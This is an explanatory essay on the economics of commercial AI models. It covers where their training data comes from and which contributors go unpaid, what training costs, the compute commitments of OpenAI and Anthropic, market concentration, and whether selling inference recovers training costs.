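# Who profits from AI models trained on unpaid data, and who pays to train them

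## How a commercial AI model is made, sold and paid for

A commercial AI model is a computer program made by applying a statistical procedure to a very large body of recorded human work, such as text, images and software code. The firm that makes it, called the developer, sells access to it. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. A customer types a request and gets back an essay, a working program or an analysis of a spreadsheet. A contributor is a person whose writing, images, code or other work was used to make the model. The leading developers spend billions of dollars on computing. Most contributors receive nothing, and few can find out whether their work was used.

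### What goes into the training data

European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained a model on, and enforcement of the rule began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the European market on 3 September 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. All four figures are the top band on the official form, so the real quantities may be much larger. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

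Scraped web pages come mainly from Common Crawl, a free public archive of copied pages, and GPTBot, OpenAI's own crawler. GPTBot goes from page to page and saves what it finds, including material from scientific repositories, government sites and community sites. OpenAI states in its help article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it may train on a public blog or a post in an open discussion forum.

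Books are harder to trace. OpenAI's summary has no entry for them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "acquired physical texts" as one source of data, which would include printed books that the firm buys and scans.

Licensed archives are collections that a publisher or platform keeps from public view and opens to a developer under a contract. User conversations come from the developers' own products. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, and Anthropic may train on the chats of people who have chosen to allow it. Developers also commission new material. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to produce examples of real office work, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes a trade in such commissions, in which firms like Mercor find specialists for developers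 and pay the specialists by the hour.

The remaining ingredient is synthetic data, which is text or images that an existing model generates. OpenAI made some of Astra's synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Those earlier models were also products of human work, so a contributor can indirectly influence a new model through them.

None of this lets contributors look up their own work. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin examined 80 of the European summaries for *GPAI Training Transparency* and found vague and incomplete information. In a separate assessment titled *Claude Opus 5*, the lab notes that Anthropic describes no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl. OpenAI does not break down its 10 trillion tokens by source.

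### From the data to a paid answer

Training is the computation that produces a model from data, together with the experiments that lead up to it. Staff first remove spam, duplicates, hate speech and adult material from the data. In the next stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could sensibly end in "right", "around" or "back". An untrained model's predictions are more or less random. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions improve.

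Pre-training takes more computing power than any other stage, according to *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025). In post-training, the next stage, the developer uses worked examples and people's judgements about which of two answers is better to turn a text predictor into a system that follows instructions.

OpenAI's claim that a finished model keeps no copies of the text it processed is too strong as a general rule. Cooper and colleagues cite research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The research found significant memorisation of copyrighted works, though the amount varied considerably between models and between works.

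Customers pay for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The model takes in the request as tokens and produces its reply one token at a time. Many models first generate reasoning tokens, a kind of rough working that customers are charged for even though it does not appear in the answer.

Businesses and programmers usually pay for inference by the token. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and a fifth of those prices for a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026 at $8 and $40, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Anthropic had cut the price of its top model to the same figures eight days earlier, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

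Suppose a lawyer sends GPT-6.2 Astra a 3,000-word contract (about 4,000 tokens) and asks which clauses are risky. The model generates 3,200 reasoning tokens, then a 600-word reply of 800 tokens. The input costs 3.2 cents and the output 16 cents, so the lawyer pays a little over 19 cents, most of it for reasoning that doesn't appear in the answer.

Individuals more often take a subscription, a flat monthly fee for use up to some limit. Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026), an entry in a software directory, listed the individual plans in September at $8, $20 and $100 or $200 a month, alongside a free version. Advertising helps pay for the free and cheapest plans. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI presented ads as a way to maintain free and cheap access, and promised to keep them out of the more expensive plans. A subscriber under the limit pays nothing extra for another question, though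 answering it costs the developer money.

### Fixed and marginal cost

A fixed cost does not rise with the number of requests a firm serves. Training is a fixed cost, since it costs the same whether the model answers one question or a billion. The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request, mainly electricity and chip time.

An invented example shows how the two interact. A model costs 100 to train and 1 per unit to serve, and the developer sells each unit at 3. Every sale leaves 2 towards the cost of training. With F for the fixed cost, p for the price, c for the marginal cost and q for the number of units sold:

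profit = (p − c) × q − F

The developer breaks even when q = F / (p − c) = 100 / (3 − 1) = 50. At 10 units, it has 30 in revenue and 110 in costs. At 50 units, revenue and costs are both 150, and at 200 units, revenue is 600 and costs are 300. If a competitor forces the price down to 2, the developer must sell 100 units to break even. At a price of 1, it never recovers the cost of training, however many units it sells.

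A developer can pay for data through a single licence fee or a royalty on each unit sold. A licence fee of 20 adds to the fixed cost and raises the break-even point from 50 units to 60. A royalty of 0.5 per unit adds to the marginal cost and raises the break-even point from 50 units to 67. The developer owes the licence fee even if nobody buys the model, but under a royalty the contributors share the risk of poor sales.

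Real accounts are more complicated. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure alone cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Developers also have to pay the fixed cost repeatedly because they replace their models so quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Unless a new model reuses much of the old one's training, the developer has only the old model's weeks as the flagship to sell its 50 units.

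### Why some data has a price

Two concepts from economics explain much about who gets paid for data. A good is non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for another, and excludable if its owner can withhold it from those who do not pay. Text, unlike a sandwich, is non-rival. After ten thousand people have read a web page about mending a dripping tap and a crawler has copied it, the page is still there for the next reader.

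The price of training data depends at least as much on whether its owner can withhold it as on how useful it is. Any number of people can use a newspaper archive or an open web page without using it up, but the newspaper can sell access because its paywall keeps readers out, which is hard to do with an open page. An open page might improve a model more than a hundred old articles would, and its writer would still have no bargaining position. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that it does not seek partnerships solely for data that is already public.

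The line between the two cases can move. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to respect it, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate". The file works only if a crawler's operator chooses to obey it. Cooper and colleagues report that bots increasingly ignore such requests and that news organisations and image libraries are moving material behind paywalls. When they wrote, the law on copying open pages for training was unsettled. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also describe a limit to non-rivalry, which is that data can lose value as it ages or as others use it. For example, when the questions of a public test leak into training data, the test stops measuring anything.

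A finished model is also non-rival, since its parameters are numbers that can be copied without taking anything away from the original. Developers make it excludable by keeping the parameters on computers they control and selling only the answers. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of that protection, because other firms can run the model and sell inference without having paid for the training. Competition among them pushes the price down towards marginal cost. The chips that run the model are rival in every case, because a chip processing one customer's request has less capacity for the next.

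### The parties, and two contributors

Users pay developers by subscription or by the token, and advertisers cover part of the cost of serving users who pay little or nothing. Developers pass much of the money on to cloud suppliers, which own the data centres, and through them to the makers of chips and memory. Cloud suppliers also sell developers' models. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell GPT-6.2 Astra to their own customers at OpenAI's price, or for a tenth more if the processing is done within the United States. Investors put in money when spending exceeds revenue, in return for a share of later profits. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, rents out computing and buys data.

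Data holders are the publishers and platforms that control access to contributors' work and can license it to developers. They often keep the whole payment. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals and found that 7 paid the people who had made the material. Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and the users get none of it.

Suppose a novelist has published one book of 90,000 words, or about 120,000 tokens. She spent three years writing it and earns a royalty on each copy sold. She has a contract and a publisher who can negotiate for her. If the publisher licensed the novel on the terms that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record for HarperCollins, $5,000 a title with half going to the author, she would receive $2,500. If a developer instead bought one printed copy and scanned it, she would earn the royalty on one sale.

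The other is a man who wrote fifty answers about home repairs on a public forum, each around 200 words, or roughly 13,000 tokens in total. He wrote them in the evenings to help strangers and never expected money. Anyone can read them, so he has nothing to withhold. If the forum's owner sells access to the archive, the fee goes to the owner. He uses the free plan of a chatbot most days.

Measured by length, her novel is at most one part in 83 million of the text used to train a model like GPT-6 Astra, and his answers are at most one part in 750 million. Length is a poor guide to value, because fifty clear explanations of a rare fault could improve a model's performance more than a long novel that resembles thousands of others. But any system for paying individuals would still have to deal with shares of the text this small.

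The novelist and the forum writer both supplied something a developer now sells, on terms neither negotiated. Who bears the cost of making the model, counting unpaid work and lost income as well as money spent on chips? Who keeps the value once people pay for answers? Are the terms fair to those whose work the developer used without asking?

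## What training costs, who pays for it and why so few can

The cost of training a model depends on how much of the work one counts. The narrowest figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. A wider figure covers all research computing, including experiments, synthetic data generation, and unreleased models. The widest adds staff and payments for data. When people discuss the cost of training a leading model, they often mean the final run, which leaves out most of the spending.

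### The final run and the research behind it

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. That is roughly $500 million of the $5 billion or so that OpenAI spent in 2024, about $27 million of Z.ai's $216 million and about $32 million of MiniMax's $141 million.

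The totals for the Chinese firms come from their listing documents, but neither firm disclosed what its final runs cost. Denain and Wu worked that out from the amount of arithmetic each model required. With N for the number of arithmetic operations, s for the most a chip can do in a second, u for the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and p for the price of renting a chip for an hour:

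cost = N / (s × u × 3,600) × p

A hypothetical model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations and is trained on chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the figure Denain and Wu used for most models. At 25% of top speed, training takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Neither the actual speed nor the price is known exactly. Denain and Wu mostly assumed speeds between 15% and 35% of the maximum for pre-training, and rents between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. Within those ranges, the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. They therefore repeated this kind of calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values and reported the middle of the results.

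Developers pay for research months before they release anything, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost $5 million or $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes research done for Hailuo. Two figures from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the comparison, also conflict. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research computing at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, while a separate Epoch AI breakdown puts it at $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. If the four-quarter figure is too low, final runs' share was below 22.6%.

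Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from outside suppliers. It leaves out research on the firm's own machines, so the true share of final runs may be below 12.3%. None of these corrections would make final runs the larger part of the bill.

The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more during research, while staff fix errors or wait between experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the cost.

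Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The direct cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). That leaves about $6.5 billion, or nearly three-quarters, for research, training and any other use. Kahn gives a higher figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, but it exceeds the entire computing bill, so it must be wrong or include other costs.

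### Staff, and the missing line for data

The listing documents also allow a look at the widest measure of cost. Epoch AI sorted the two companies' expenses into four groups:

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
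| Other | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million |

Research computing and staff together cost MiniMax $190 million in nine months and Z.ai $255 million in six. Those sums slightly overstate the cost of making models, since some of the staff presumably worked in sales or accounting. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, estimates a similar pattern at Anthropic in 2025, with research computing accounting for $4.1 billion of $9.7 billion in total expenses.

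The breakdown doesn't list data separately. If MiniMax or Z.ai paid publishers or platforms, the money is probably in "other", which covers everything except computing and staff. Research computing also includes some spending on data, because generating synthetic data takes chip time. The accounts therefore don't show how much of a model's cost goes to the people and companies that supplied the material.

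A flat fee for training data that a leading developer would barely notice could be a serious obstacle for a small one. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, which would be 0.15% of what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate. It would take 67 contracts of that size to equal a tenth of Anthropic's spending, while a single one would have been about a seventh of everything MiniMax spent.

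A firm's accounts also include only what the firm pays. The novelist spent three years writing the text, but she and her publisher bore that cost, so it doesn't appear in any developer's expenses.

### How fast the bill is growing

Anthropic's computing bill was nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. At a fourfold rate, a bill of $1 billion becomes $64 billion in three years.

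Those figures include inference, so they overstate the growth of training if customers' use is growing faster than research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing about equally between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

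Most of this money goes into data centres, which are buildings full of chips. A data centre's size is usually given as the electrical power it can draw, and one gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 average American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Over five years, operating costs come to $4.5 billion, little more than a tenth of the total. An idle data centre therefore costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, which helps explain why owners want tenants who promise to pay whether or not they use it.

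OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's price, building that much would cost about $72 billion, several times what OpenAI spent on computing that year. OpenAI didn't have to raise that money because it rents nearly all the hardware it uses, as Anthropic does.

### Paying, carrying the risk and ending up poorer

"Who pays for training?" can mean who provides the money, who loses it if the model doesn't sell, or who ends up poorer without having signed a contract. Economists call the last of these the incidence of a cost.

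Investors pay for training and lose their money if the revenue never comes. Anthropic's investors now include the general public. The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors who later make a profit have paid for training in the first sense but are not poorer for it.

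Close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to one cloud supplier, Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors. But cloud suppliers must pay for construction before developers pay them, and if a developer stops paying, the supplier is left with the building. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

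One of Anthropic's deals divides the risk among several parties. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion in loans for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If the rent stops, Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more of these systems go into use, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom then covers what is still owed on $30 billion of the loans, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, and its lenders are repaid last.

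The largest guaranteed portion of the debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed portion pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for at most that much of the saving, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first, which also lowers their rate. Google gives similar support to lenders behind five data centres, built with $15.2 billion of debt, that will house Anthropic's equipment.

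Customers repay part of the cost of training whenever they pay more than the marginal cost of an answer. They carry little of the risk, since most can leave, and buying leaves them better off as long as the answer is worth more to them than its price. A developer also can't simply charge them for its mistakes. If the developer in the earlier example spends another 100 on capacity it never uses while a competitor charges 2 per unit, it still has to charge about 2, and its shareholders or lenders bear the loss.

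A data centre can raise electricity bills for nearby households. Suppose an electricity company spends $1 billion on new lines and substations for a data centre. If the company spreads the expense evenly over every unit of electricity it sells, and the data centre uses 30% of them, other customers pay $700 million. They pay nothing if the company charges the data centre the full amount. If the data centre closes after five years, the remaining customers may have to finish paying for lines they don't need. A shortage of power stations could also raise electricity prices across the region.

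A data centre can also lower other customers' bills. Most of the cost of an electricity network is fixed, so a large new customer can take over part of what households were already paying. If the existing network costs $2 billion a year and the data centre pays 30% of that, other customers save $600 million a year. Whether a household gains or loses depends on how the electricity company divides its costs, how much it has to build and how long the data centre stays.

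### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Developers have to reserve computing capacity years before they know how much of it they can sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for weak growth, around the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that those obligations were put at $900.9 billion in a 10 November 2026 amendment to the company's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares. Most of that is for computing and the infrastructure around it.

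The payments stretch over nearly two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. Kahn reports that contracted sales still to be delivered stood at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

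Anthropic owes some of the money regardless of demand. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can end the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. With Microsoft, it can also cancel any undelivered block of capacity.

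The agreement with SpaceX, which rents out data centres built for its own AI business, began on much looser terms. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Paying for the notice period would have cost Anthropic less than $4 billion at the full monthly rate. The two companies have since extended the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

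*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70% of the value of a larger group of seven contracts, or about $441 billion of $630 billion, cannot be cancelled. That percentage does not apply to the later total of $900.9 billion, which includes other obligations.

Renting compute short-term instead is also expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames Anthropic's return to an operating loss in the third quarter on this spending.

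Press reports have given very different totals for the commitments, partly because Anthropic amended its prospectus twice in two weeks and partly because the reports count different things:

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing from the main partners | Kahn, 26 October |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini, 26 October |
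| $630 billion | Seven agreements for computing services and leased equipment | Tully, 27 October |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn, 26 October |
| $895.4 billion | Computing and infrastructure commitments in the amendment of 2 November | Sean, 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes, 14 November |

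Even the larger totals may be incomplete. Sean notes that Anthropic omitted $125–150 billion of later Google capacity from its table of obligations on 2 November. If the next amendment also omitted this capacity, the full amount is above $1 trillion.

### Why high fixed costs favour a few sellers

The argument that AI will have only a few sellers starts from the average cost of a unit. In the invented example, one developer can supply 200 units for 300, but two developers supplying 100 units each would spend 400 in total, because both have to pay 100 for training. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could.

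Real markets often have more than one seller even so, and the same example shows how many can survive. If Q is the number of units that all developers together can sell, and p, c and F are again the price, the marginal cost and the fixed cost, the largest number of equal-sized developers that can break even is:

n = Q × (p − c) / F

When training costs 100, the price is 3 and sales are 200 units, there is room for four. If training costs 400 and sales stay the same, there is room for one. Competition also reduces the number. If it lowers the price from 3 to 2 while training still costs 100, there is room for only two.

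An established developer has already spent its 100 and would rather sell at 1.50 than lose the customer, since that price still covers the cost of serving the request. A newcomer that has yet to spend its 100 would do better to stay out if it expects its arrival to push the price down to 1.50, even though today's price looks attractive.

Borrowing costs can widen the gap between established AI companies and newcomers. Broadcom and Google used their credit to back Anthropic's equipment and buildings because they expected to profit from the business. A newcomer without such a backer would have to borrow at a rate closer to 8.5%, if it could borrow that much.

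By the same formula, however, rising training costs reduce the number of sellers only if they grow faster than demand. Demand has recently grown faster, at least for Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was, by Tully's account, 14 times what it was a year earlier. A market growing like this can support several developers with high training costs. It is more likely to become concentrated if sales slow while training costs keep rising.

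Computing power is divided among AI developers in a way that fits a market with a few large companies better than one heading quickly for a single winner. Epoch AI measures each developer's computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, so owning the chips is evidently not enough to win customers for a model.

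Those five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest was available for smaller developers, other kinds of AI and firms that run open-weight models, but that may not last. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

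Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long beyond that point. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Once the leaders use most of the available computing, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. To sustain the quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

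### Cheaper models and public money

MiniMax and Z.ai are the best evidence that smaller companies can also train models. MiniMax spent about one thirty-fifth as much on research computing as OpenAI had in 2024, and Z.ai spent about one twenty-third as much. Both released models that people paid to use.

Later entrants should in principle spend less, because they can learn from the leaders what works. If a developer could skip all exploration and pay only for final runs like OpenAI's in 2024, it would need $500 million, compared with the $5 billion OpenAI spent. A developer that skipped exploration would also use a larger share of its research computing for final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Followers appear to save some of the cost of research but still have to do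 a good deal of their own.

Entering the market is also easier than making a profit in it. MiniMax took in $53 million and spent $314 million over nine months, while Z.ai took in $27 million and spent $312 million over six months. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures suggest that a firm can build and sell a model for a few hundred million dollars, but not that it can recover that money while competing with developers that spend a hundred times as much.

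A public institution doesn't need to recover the fixed cost of training because taxpayers cover it, so the model can exist even if it never earns anything. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model that they trained on a publicly funded supercomputer. They used openly available data and left out pages from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including pages copied before the owners asked.

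Public funding changes who pays for training but doesn't make it cheaper. A government could consider funding a research programme the size of MiniMax's, which needs about $140 million of computing a year. Matching Anthropic would take nearly $40 billion of computing a year at the current rate, about the price of building a new one-gigawatt data centre every year. Public models are therefore a realistic alternative to commercial ones, but are much less likely to keep up with the most expensive of them.

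Someone also has to pay for inference, and a free service would need a continuing subsidy that grows with use. If the forum writer's government provided the subsidy, his taxes would help pay for the model whether or not he used it.

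## Whether selling inference repays the cost of training

A commercial developer has no taxpayer behind it and must recover the cost of training from what customers pay for answers. Gross margin measures how much of each sale is available for that. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research and training:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) / revenue

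Cost of revenue is the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly inference. Gross profit is revenue minus cost of revenue. A developer that sells answers for $100 and spends $60 on serving them has a gross profit of $40, or a gross margin of 40%.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025

OpenAI does not publish its accounts, but a source leaked its audited statements to Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of AI companies' finances. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) lists the main line items for two years. According to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), the Financial Times reported matching totals for 2025.

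| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Gross profit | $1.05 billion | $5.57 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

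The gross margin rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, and the share of research and development spending that gross profit covered rose from 13% to 29%. Gross profit grew fivefold, while research and development spending grew about two and a half times. The gap between them still doubled, from $6.8 billion to $13.6 billion, because the spending started from a much higher level.

According to leaked accounts, OpenAI had 43 cents left from each dollar of sales in 2025 after the cost of serving customers, so with enough sales it could in principle repay any fixed cost. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* points out that this contradicts Zitron, who had argued for years that AI companies lose money even on paying customers, which would mean that growth only makes their losses larger.

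A reader of that article objected that gross margin ignores the cost of winning customers. OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, slightly more than its gross profit, which left none of that profit for research. Some of that marketing presumably brought in customers who will pay for years. OpenAI could also cut it later, though its growth would probably slow.

### The cost of serving people who don't pay

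Only about 5% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users paid for it in early 2026, Muppidi (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*, published by the technology publication The Information. OpenAI's financial forecasts put its 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, with $4.5 billion for paying users and $3.9 billion for everyone else.

The inference bill is larger than the $7.5 billion that OpenAI's auditors accepted as the whole cost of revenue. If both figures are right, OpenAI books at least $0.9 billion of inference under another heading, most likely sales and marketing. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) guessed this in *Can AI companies become profitable?* before the accounts leaked, because press reports of OpenAI's marketing costs made little sense otherwise. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI describes the free service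 as a way to drive "broad adoption".

One detail in the accounts counts against this explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier, received only about $0.5 billion of the sales and marketing money. Either other suppliers handled most of the free use, or OpenAI books much of its cost elsewhere. The margin for 2025 depends heavily on the answer:

| What counts as the cost of serving customers | Cost | Gross margin | Share of research and development covered |
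|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users only | $4.5 billion | 66% | 45% |
| Audited cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | 43% | 29% |
| All inference, for paying and free users | $8.4 billion | 36% | 24% |
| Audited cost of revenue plus all inference for free users | $11.4 billion | 13% | 9% |

The last row is close to a worst case because it rests on the assumption that the audited figure includes no inference for free users. Figures from an earlier leak could make the result worse. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* reports $8.67 billion of inference costs in the first nine months of 2025, though that total may include work other than serving customers. Reclassifying costs changes the margin but not the operating loss, which remains $20.92 billion.

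Treating the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense made more sense when they brought in no money. Once their questions generate advertising sales, answering them is a direct cost of those sales. OpenAI's advertising was earning $1 billion a year by August 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra. OpenAI expected to spend $4.8 billion on inference for free users in 2026, about a third of its $14.1 billion inference bill, so advertising covered roughly a fifth of that cost.

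Whether the margin rose or fell depends on how it is measured. The audited margin rose from 28% to 43%, while the margin OpenAI reported to investors fell from 40% to 33%. Muppidi attributes the fall partly to free users and partly to servers that OpenAI had to rent at short notice when demand exceeded its forecasts. Video generation and reasoning models also use more computing per request. Among paying users alone, the share of revenue left after inference rose from about 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. Lower server rents, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription all contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*.

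### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*). By the second quarter of 2026, this had fallen to 48 cents. The 2026 figures below come from Parekh, Tully and Sacra's *Anthropic*, and those for the first quarter were calculated by subtraction.

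| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | $1.67 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | $0.97 billion profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | $0.57 billion loss |

These computing costs include research, so they give only a minimum for the gross margin. If Anthropic had used all its computing in the first half of 2026 to serve customers, it would still have kept 45% of its revenue, before smaller direct costs such as customer support. If serving customers cost only the $2.4 billion that Kahn reports, the margin was 85%, far above the 40% Anthropic had expected for 2025. Because Kahn's computing figures are in doubt, the 45% minimum is the safer number.

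Anthropic's revenue is also hard to compare with OpenAI's because the two companies count it differently. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the marketplace's share as a sales and marketing expense, while OpenAI leaves Microsoft's share out of revenue.

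Suppose a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $20, and the developer spends $40 on inference. Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 60%, while OpenAI's gives revenue of $80 and a margin of 50%, although both developers end up with $40.

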